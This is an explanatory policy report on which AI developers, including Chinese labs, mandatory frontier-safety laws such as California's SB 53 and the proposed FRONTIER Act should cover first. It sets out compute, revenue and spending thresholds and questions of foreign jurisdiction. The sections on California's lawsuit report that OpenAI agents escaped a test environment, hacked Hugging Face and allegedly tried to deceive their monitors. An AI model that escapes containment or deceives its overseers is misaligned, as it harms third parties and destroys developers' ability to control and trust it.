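# Which AI companies a mandatory frontier regime should cover first, including Chinese developers

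## What a frontier regime is and which companies are in question

A frontier regime is a set of binding rules for companies that develop frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. The rules address catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large property losses that a model could help cause. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, the European Union's AI Act includes such rules, and a bill is before the US Congress. Each law sets conditions for coverage, and a company that meets all of them is a covered developer and must comply with the law.

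California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. This definition leaves copyright disputes and biased hiring tools to other laws.

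### What the rules require

The central duty is to publish a safety framework that explains how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects the model from theft. California law requires large developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

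The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further. It would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The largest developers would also need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough.

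According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers to maintain ways of shutting down their own systems.

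Much of this began as voluntary practice. The major developers were already publishing frameworks before California legislated, but the legislature complained in SB 53 that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Voluntary schemes continue alongside the laws. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A company that makes a pledge chooses its terms and can later change them, with some damage to its reputation. Under the FRONTIER Act, each violation could cost a company up to $1 million per day. Companies also decide for themselves whether to make a pledge, whereas a legislature writing a binding rule has to define which companies it covers.

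### Training compute and the tests for coverage

Most frontier laws start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one such operation. For a standard language model the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, gives an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. The 6 is a count of work per parameter per token: about two operations to process the token and about four to work out how the parameter should change. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

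6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law covers a model or its developer, usually 10^25 FLOP (the EU) or 10^26 FLOP (California). The model in the example is small, at about 1/130 of the EU threshold and 1/1,300 of the Californian one. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after training on roughly 17 trillion tokens. The formula holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, P should count only the active ones.

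A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method if the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin is wide for a developer near the 10^25 FLOP threshold, since one that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25.

A model's compute total also depends on what the rules count. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer later discards. It excludes the compute that went into the "parent" model in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer that distils from a much larger model can therefore gain some of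 that model's ability while its own count stays low.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute this way. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and a company that cuts compute to escape the rule will usually end up with a weaker model. Training cost also rises with compute. At the prices the paper assumes, renting the chips for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, which puts most start-ups and universities well below the threshold.

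They also call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but none of these links is tight. They would use compute only as a first filter, followed by closer tests of the model. A fixed threshold also changes in meaning over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper chips bring smaller companies over it, which is a reason to raise it.

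Legislators have dealt with the problem of small companies by adding a second condition. A revenue test covers only developers with revenue above a set level, such as the $500 million a year that marks a "large" developer in California. A spending test covers only developers that spend more than a set amount on AI development. The FRONTIER Act combines a spending test with a lower revenue threshold. A start-up with rich investors and few customers may fail a revenue test but pass a spending test.

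Both tests usually count the figures of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. Without that rule, a wealthy group could put its AI work in a subsidiary with little income.

A host is a company that runs another developer's model on its own servers and sells access to it. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as whoever trained the model or began to train it, so a company that only hosts a model does not qualify. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company can host a foreign open-weight model even if the developer has no presence in the company's country.

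### The companies

The candidates fall into three groups. AI labs are companies whose main business is building AI models. Hyperscalers are technology companies that run very large data centres, here Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The third group, Chinese developers, includes both AI labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai) and large technology groups (Alibaba and Tencent). They are grouped together because a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento would have to enforce its rules against them in China.

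| Group | Company | Country | Main business | Leading model, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | OpenAI | United States | AI models | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| | Anthropic | United States | AI models | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | AI models, within SpaceX | Grok 4.7 |
| Hyperscalers | Google | United States | Search, advertising, cloud | Gemini 4 Carbon |
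| | Meta | United States | Social networks, advertising | Muse Wonder |
| | Microsoft | United States | Software, cloud | None in Arena's top ten |
| | Amazon | United States | Online retail, cloud | None in Arena's top ten |
| Chinese developers | DeepSeek | China | AI models | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| | Moonshot | China | AI models | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| | Z.ai | China | AI models | GLM-5.3 |
| | Alibaba | China | Online retail, cloud | Qwen4-Max |
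| | Tencent | China | Games, social media | Hunyuan 4 (Hy4) |

Arena is a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Chinese technology site ITHome publishes Arena's rankings every week. Its 30 November edition, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) ("weekly chart of large AI models"), lists no model from Microsoft or Amazon in the top ten for either general use or web development. Both companies have enormous resources, so a rule based only on size would put them among the first companies covered.

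Chinese models are also not always open-weight. Alibaba built its reputation on downloadable models, but The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max and promised to release smaller versions.

### Why some companies should come first

One obstacle to covering every developer at once is the limited supply of people able to check them. An auditor who spends months on a company with a mediocre model can't spend that time on one with a dangerous model. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give what an analysis for the California Assembly called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The European Commission has also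 said that outside evaluators are still developing and that their methods may at first be inconsistent.

Compliance costs also weigh most on small firms, because companies must do much of the work of writing a framework, running risk assessments and hiring an auditor whatever their income. SB 53 aims to spare "smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also states that such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need to legislate again.

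Finally, the risk differs between companies, at least if capability is a guide to it. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, published a composite index covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, the highest among Chinese models released or intended for release as open weights.

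Arena's rankings, which are based on user votes, show much smaller gaps between companies. In its general ranking Google came first with 1,527 points and Meta fourth with 1,512, while the highest Chinese model, Moonshot's older Kimi K3, had 1,488. By the usual formula for such scores, Google's 39-point lead over Kimi K3 means winning about 56% of direct comparisons. ITHome cautions that the votes record users' preferences and do not test absolute ability. For a regulator worried about cyberattacks or weapons, the Artificial Analysis index is probably the better guide, though neither measures danger directly.

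There are four grounds for putting a company near the front:

- **Capability.** A company whose models can do more can, other things being equal, cause more harm. This ground is the closest to the purpose of the rules and the hardest to write into a statute, which is why legislators fall back on compute.
- **Resources.** A rich company can bear the cost of compliance and can pay for the next large training run. Wealth alone says little about what it has built.
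- **Record of incidents.** Past thefts of model weights, losses of control or harmful releases are evidence about how a company behaves. The evidence favours companies that look less hard for trouble or report less of it.
- **Reach.** A duty does little if the regulator cannot make the company perform it.

The first three grounds can point to a company that the fourth would put last, and with foreign developers this happens often.

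### Three powers over a foreign company

Extraterritorial reach is the application of a country's law to conduct or companies outside its territory. Lawyers divide it into three powers, which the ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, lists as jurisdiction to prescribe, to adjudicate and to enforce.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make a rule that applies to the company. Kaczorowska-Ireland, in *Jurisdiction*, quotes the Institute's definition: a state makes its law "applicable to the activities, relations, or status of persons". International law accepts several grounds for this power. The Institute's current restatement of the law, excerpted by the online casebook H2O, includes conduct within a state's territory and conduct abroad that has a substantial effect there. California could use the territorial ground if a Chinese developer sells access to customers in the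 state. If the developer only posts its weights online, California would have to argue that doing so has a substantial effect in the state, and a serious attack there using the model would be a strong example.

Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to bring a company before a court or tribunal. The company usually needs some connection with the country, such as an office or regular business there. Some laws create a connection by requiring a foreign company to appoint a local representative, a person or firm in the country who answers to the regulator on its behalf.

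Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to carry out a legal decision by, for example, collecting a fine, seizing property or blocking a service. A state can ordinarily do this only on its own territory, unless another state agrees to help. A developer with offices, bank accounts and paying customers in the country has a lot to lose by ignoring a judgment, but one with none of these can ignore it, leaving the regulator only the measures it can take at home. The European Commission, for instance, can order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, cutting off access would largely end its use there. If it is an open-weight model, copies would remain on the machines of everyone who had downloaded it.

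## California, New York and Illinois: a compute line and a revenue line

California, New York and Illinois all use the same two thresholds to decide coverage, 10^26 FLOP of training compute and $500 million of annual revenue. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The bill to do so (New York State Senate, 2026) takes most of its definitions word for word from California's law.

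Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### Who is covered

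In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above 10^26 FLOP and has used, or intends to use, at least that much computing power. Because intending to use that much is enough, coverage can begin when training starts, before anyone knows what the model can do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves out the words about intention, so a company partway through its first large run could argue that it is not yet covered.

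The California and New York definitions also refer to computing power that the developer itself has used. If a firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 10^23 FLOP, the result is still a frontier model, because the model's total includes the original training run. The firm is probably not a frontier developer, though, because it used only a small fraction of that compute itself.

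A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The revenue can come from any business in any country. Companies are affiliates only if they are linked by control, which none of the three laws defines. The total therefore excludes the revenue of a minority investor without control.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
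|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Large developer | Over $500 million a year with affiliates | Over $500 million a year with affiliates | Over $500 million a year with affiliates |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
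| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What each tier owes

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois bar developers from retaliating against employees who raise concerns about such risks. New York dropped its own whistleblower provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes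 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Large developers must also provide the safety framework and the risk-assessment summaries. They must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company. This last requirement matters because a lab may use its best model internally for months before selling access to it.

In New York and Illinois a large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists its offices there, its contact persons and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more. Large developers share the cost of administering the law, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day. New York's law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

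The main penalty clause in each law applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals a serious incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. California's attorney general might be able to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices. Otherwise, compliance by smaller developers depends mostly on their willingness to comply and on employees who report violations. In California, those employees can sue over retaliation.

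### Why the laws count revenue

California's legislature wanted to spare small companies, and it raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was under negotiation. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several changes meant "to address opposition concerns". The same changes removed the independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

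Anthropic supported the bill and also favoured a threshold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) that the threshold keeps the law from stifling start-ups. The article calls it a profit threshold, but the law uses revenue. A profit test would exempt every lab still losing money.

National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the version Hochul signed defined covered developers by the cost of their compute, and that the amendments replaced that measure with the $500 million revenue test.

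Under the present rule, a lab that has spent heavily but sold nothing stays in the lower tier. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, a lab with $2 billion from investors could pay for 28 runs with no customers. It would be a frontier developer from the first run, but it would not have to produce a framework or summaries of internal risk. If it never released a model, it would not have to produce even the short report.

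The test also lags, because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A lab that opened in January 2027 and earned $2 billion by December would not become a large developer until January 1, 2028. Its audit duty in Illinois would begin 90 days later.

There is still a reasonable case for the rule. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, every company knows on January 1 which tier it is in, and a lab with no customers has few users who could misuse its models. But some of the risks these laws address don't depend on customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not released one of the two models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A lab with no revenue could run the same kind of test.

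California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions. The stated aim for the upper tier, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53, is to cover "well-resourced frontier developers", which would include a lab with billions from investors and no sales. The department must also consider whether a company can tell in advance that it will be covered and whether outsiders can check. The department can only recommend changes. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, so any change now needs a new statute.

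### Frameworks published in 2026

Most of the companies SB 53 was written for had little to change. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Bloomberg Law that they were "basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025). The law probably would not have passed otherwise. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with other approaches up to June 2026, finds that modest bills modelled on industry practice became law while stricter ones failed.

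Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The policies were mostly voluntary, and some of the twelve companies may never have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published new or fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute judges that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. SB 53 allows this because it requires a company to describe its approach to each topic but sets no standard the approach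 must meet.

It is harder to tell which large developers failed to publish. SB 53 creates no public list of covered developers and does not require a company to announce that it has crossed either line. If a company has no framework on its website, an outsider can't easily tell whether it is breaking the law or has stayed below 10^26 FLOP. From 2027, New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but finding a company that should have filed and didn't will still take some knowledge of its training runs.

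A developer that publishes a framework must also follow it. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in the newsletter modelrepublic, raised a similar question about Google, which promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Google first told the newsletter that an upgraded version of its Deep Think system ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newsletter inferred that users had already had access to a new model. Google maintained that it had run additional safety tests before the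 launch.

### California's case against OpenAI

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, and the other two laws were not yet in force in 2026. California sued a frontier developer that year, but apparently on other grounds. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

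OpenAI disputes the basis of the case. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

SB 53 may have been the weaker tool because a critical safety incident under the law generally requires death, bodily injury or harm on the law's catastrophic scale. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. An attack on one company that injured nobody would probably not qualify. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive their monitors, but the state would still have to prove the increase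 in risk.

The remedies also differ. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Unfair Competition Law claim seeks only $2,500 per violation, so the state would need to prove 400 violations to reach the same sum. But the state also asks the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to take away profits from the alleged misconduct, and SB 53's penalty section provides neither remedy. These general laws also have no compute or revenue threshold, so California could bring similar claims against a lab that SB 53 places in the lower tier or doesn't cover.

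### Anthropic's two documents

A company can satisfy SB 53 with a document separate from its existing safety policy. Anthropic did this on December 19, 2025, with its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the new document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and other regulations. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and, by the company's description, sets out its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. According to the website TensorFeed (2026), OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, with a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its existing Preparedness Framework.

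A large developer can be fined for not following its statutory framework, but breaking a promise in a separate voluntary policy is not in itself a violation. This gives companies a reason to put their firmest promises in the voluntary policy and more cautious wording in the statutory framework.

In 2026, AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic's compliance framework as a "weaker" alternative to its scaling policy and objected that it contained no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the criticism on his blog, thezvi. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages the risks of internal use, but a developer can meet that requirement without committing to much.

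Amodei's reply to Calvin defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

The flexibility argument has some force, since a company that could be fined for every missed promise might promise less. But SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could have used the scaling policy as its statutory framework and still revised it. Keeping the two documents separate mainly protects the company from penalties for departing from the scaling policy between revisions. Even then, the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk covers what Anthropic tells the public about its voluntary policy.

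### Developers with no office in the state

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as any "person" who trains a large enough model, and doesn't require the developer or the model to be in California. On its face, the law therefore covers a lab in Hangzhou as much as one in San Francisco, though a court might well interpret it to require some connection with the state.

New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". This is still broad, because deploying a model means making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes releasing its weights. If a company in Manhattan runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers, the model is operating in New York even though its developer has done nothing there. Illinois's law uses similar wording, but only for the duty to file a disclosure statement.

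New York would cover a Chinese developer that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP if someone used the model in the state. The developer would count as a large developer if its group's worldwide revenue also exceeded $500 million. Many capable models may fall below the compute line, which would exempt their developers regardless of revenue.

None of the three laws requires a foreign developer to appoint a local representative. The New York and Illinois disclosure statements must name contact persons, but those people can live anywhere. A developer that ignored the disclosure requirement would owe $365,000 after a year, plus its share of the administrative costs, and the state would have trouble collecting from a company with no property in the United States.

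New York might try to fine a host instead. The clause that sets the $1,000 daily penalty applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, and the law never defines a large frontier model. A cloud company in New York that ran an unregistered Chinese model could therefore face a claim. But a court would more likely limit the penalty to companies that had a duty to file, which only large frontier developers have.

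No Chinese developer was among METR's twelve companies in December 2025. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public records law, so the public does not know whether a Chinese developer has since sent the state anything. The duty to file had not yet begun in New York or Illinois.

### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits the jurisdiction of state courts. They can usually hear a claim against a company with no base in the state only if the company deliberately directed its business there and the claim relates to that business. In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a California court could not hear a claim against a Japanese maker of tyre valves. The company knew that some of its valves reached California inside other firms' products. Four justices thought the company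 must also have done something aimed at the state, and eight agreed that making it defend itself there would be unreasonable.

A Chinese developer that sells subscriptions to Californians would have a weaker case against California's jurisdiction than the valve maker in *Asahi* had, while one that only posts its weights on a website open to the whole world would be in a similar position. California would have a better argument than the claimant in *Asahi*, a Taiwanese company seeking money from a Japanese one, because the state would be enforcing its own safety law.

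Courts also read Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce as a limit on the states, but a state can still attach conditions to products sold within its borders, even when producers elsewhere must change their methods. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. New York's scope clause fits that reasoning better than SB 53, which on its face covers even a model that nobody has offered in California. MultiState suggests that the narrower scope may help New York's law withstand legal challenges.

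State laws that affect foreign commerce face a stricter test, because courts also ask whether they prevent the country from speaking with one voice abroad. Courts can also strike down a state law that conflicts with the president's foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. Like much of SB 53, the law required only disclosure, but it conflicted with the president's agreements with European governments on settling Holocaust-era insurance claims. The three AI laws treat American and foreign developers alike, so a similar conflict is less likely. A state law aimed at Chinese developers would be much more vulnerable to challenge, particularly if the federal government were negotiating with China over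 AI.

American companies have other constitutional objections to disclosure laws. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes xAI's lawsuit against a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and the Fifth by forcing it to give up trade secrets. Similar arguments could threaten the duty to publish a safety framework. A developer operating only in China probably could not use the free-speech argument, since the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

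## The FRONTIER Act: tiers set by revenue and spending

Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. The bill starts from the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the state laws, but it divides developers above that threshold into three tiers based on their revenue and AI spending. It would also override much of what the states have passed.

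### The three tiers

A developer's tier depends on its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates. Companies in higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; incident reports |
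| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending figure includes money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, even if the company's accounts spread the cost over several years. It leaves out the cost of running models for customers. A developer that uses the same chips for both training and serving customers would have to divide the cost of the chips between the two, and the bill gives no method for this. The method its accountants choose could determine the developer's tier if its spending is near a threshold.

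Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Losing control of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which California's narrower definition may not cover.

The smallest developers would also face real penalties because the bill's daily fines, unlike the main fines in the state laws, apply at every tier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model from a developer at any tier. A company that broke a suspension order could owe $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

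A large developer's framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary, whereas the state laws mostly let companies choose their own standards. At the top tier, the licensed verifier would treat precautions as adequate if they kept a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

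### What changed after the June draft

The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The draft set its tiers by revenue alone. A company counted as a frontier developer if its revenue in the preceding calendar year was more than $50 million, and as a large one if it was more than $500 million. A statement from Trahan's office, carried by Capitol Releases, describes the July bill as the product of seven weeks of feedback.

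The July version removed the revenue condition from the lowest tier, so a lab with no revenue now has duties from its first large training run. It also cut the revenue needed for the large tier to $50 million over three years, an average of about $17 million a year, which is one-thirtieth of the draft's figure. But it added a requirement that a large developer must have spent $1 billion on AI.

Some companies would have fewer obligations under the new test. Suppose an industrial group has annual revenue of $20 billion, has spent $800 million on AI over three years, and has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP. The June draft and the state laws would treat it as a large developer, but H.R. 9925 would place it in the lowest tier.

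The draft also combined the compliance audit with the judgment of adequacy in a single review by a licensed verifier. H.R. 9925 separates the two and requires a licensed verifier only for very large developers.

### Two invented labs

A lab that has earned $40 million and spent $3 billion over the past 36 months, and has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, would not be in the large tier. It has spent three times the required amount, but its revenue is $10 million too low. It would have to report on the models it releases and on any serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, an auditor or a registration, and would not have to tell the government about risks from models it uses internally.

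This is still more than the June draft would have required, since the lab's revenue would have exempted it completely. California would also place it in the lower tier. If the lab launched a successful product, it could become a large developer within weeks, because the bill requires each company's totals to be recalculated on the first day of every month. Once the law had been in force for a year, the lab would then have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

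A second lab has earned $6 billion and spent $9 billion. It meets the revenue condition for the very large tier but falls $1 billion short on spending, so it is only a large developer. An auditor would check whether it kept its promises, but no licensed verifier would judge whether those promises were good enough.

That might not last long. If the lab now spends $500 million a month, and it spent $100 million in each month that drops out of the 36-month window, its total rises by $400 million a month and would pass $10 billion after three months. The state laws, by contrast, update a company's tier only once a year.

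### Requiring both revenue and spending

The spending condition keeps a rich company with a small AI programme out of the higher tiers, which makes some sense if most of the danger comes from companies that train many large models. But it could also keep out a company that does train many large models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a company could rent the chips for 14 runs of 10^26 FLOP and still spend less than $1 billion, before salaries and other costs.

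The revenue condition is harder to defend, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford an audit. If an audit cost $5 million, the first hypothetical lab would spend about 0.5% of its average yearly budget on it. The condition mainly exempts labs that have raised a lot of money but sell little, and the state laws leave the same gap.

Congress could drop the revenue condition and keep the spending condition. The first lab would then become a large developer, while a start-up that had trained one model for $100 million would stay in the lowest tier. Making either condition enough on its own would be worse, because that start-up would become a large developer as soon as its sales passed $50 million.

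The bill's definition of an affiliate also needs fixing. It covers an entity that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns the developer directly. The sponsors probably meant to include direct control, since it is the simplest corporate arrangement.

### Thresholds that can rise but not fall

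The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise, but not lower, any of them by regulation. The bill directs the Under Secretary to aim for thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. It also lists advances in algorithms among the factors to consider, although these are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

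For example, suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 5 × 10^25 two years later. A developer could then train an equally capable model without any duties under the Act. The Under Secretary could do nothing about it, even with the emergency power, which applies only to frontier models.

If an agency could lower the threshold as well as raise it, companies planning training runs would find it harder to know whether the law would cover them, and an official might extend the rules to hundreds of small developers that Congress never meant to regulate. But limiting the power to lower it would address much of this concern. Congress could set a minimum threshold or require the Under Secretary to show that models below the current line had dangerous capabilities. Any lower threshold could also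 take effect only after 180 days' notice, the delay that the bill already requires for increases.

### Foreign developers and the missing agent

The bill covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a large enough model. In American law, foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese developer would qualify if it sells access to American customers, but not if it sells only within China.

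Open-weight releases are less clear. The model would come within the bill if anyone used it in American commerce, but the developer must also be operating there. Posting files on a public website from Hangzhou might not count as operating in American commerce. A developer that also sold support or access to American companies would find it harder to argue that the bill doesn't cover it.

Another gap is that spending, unlike revenue, counts only if it is "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". A Chinese group could argue that the salaries it pays in Hangzhou and the data centres it builds from Chinese parts are domestic Chinese commerce. Its purchases of American chips would still count. But if the argument succeeded, a group that had spent $5 billion on AI might have less than $1 billion that counted, and it would stay in the lowest tier whatever its revenue.

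Large developers would have to register with the Under Secretary, giving their main address, any offices in the United States, their principal owners and three points of contact. Operating without registration would cost $10,000 a day, ten times New York's penalty, or $3.65 million over a year.

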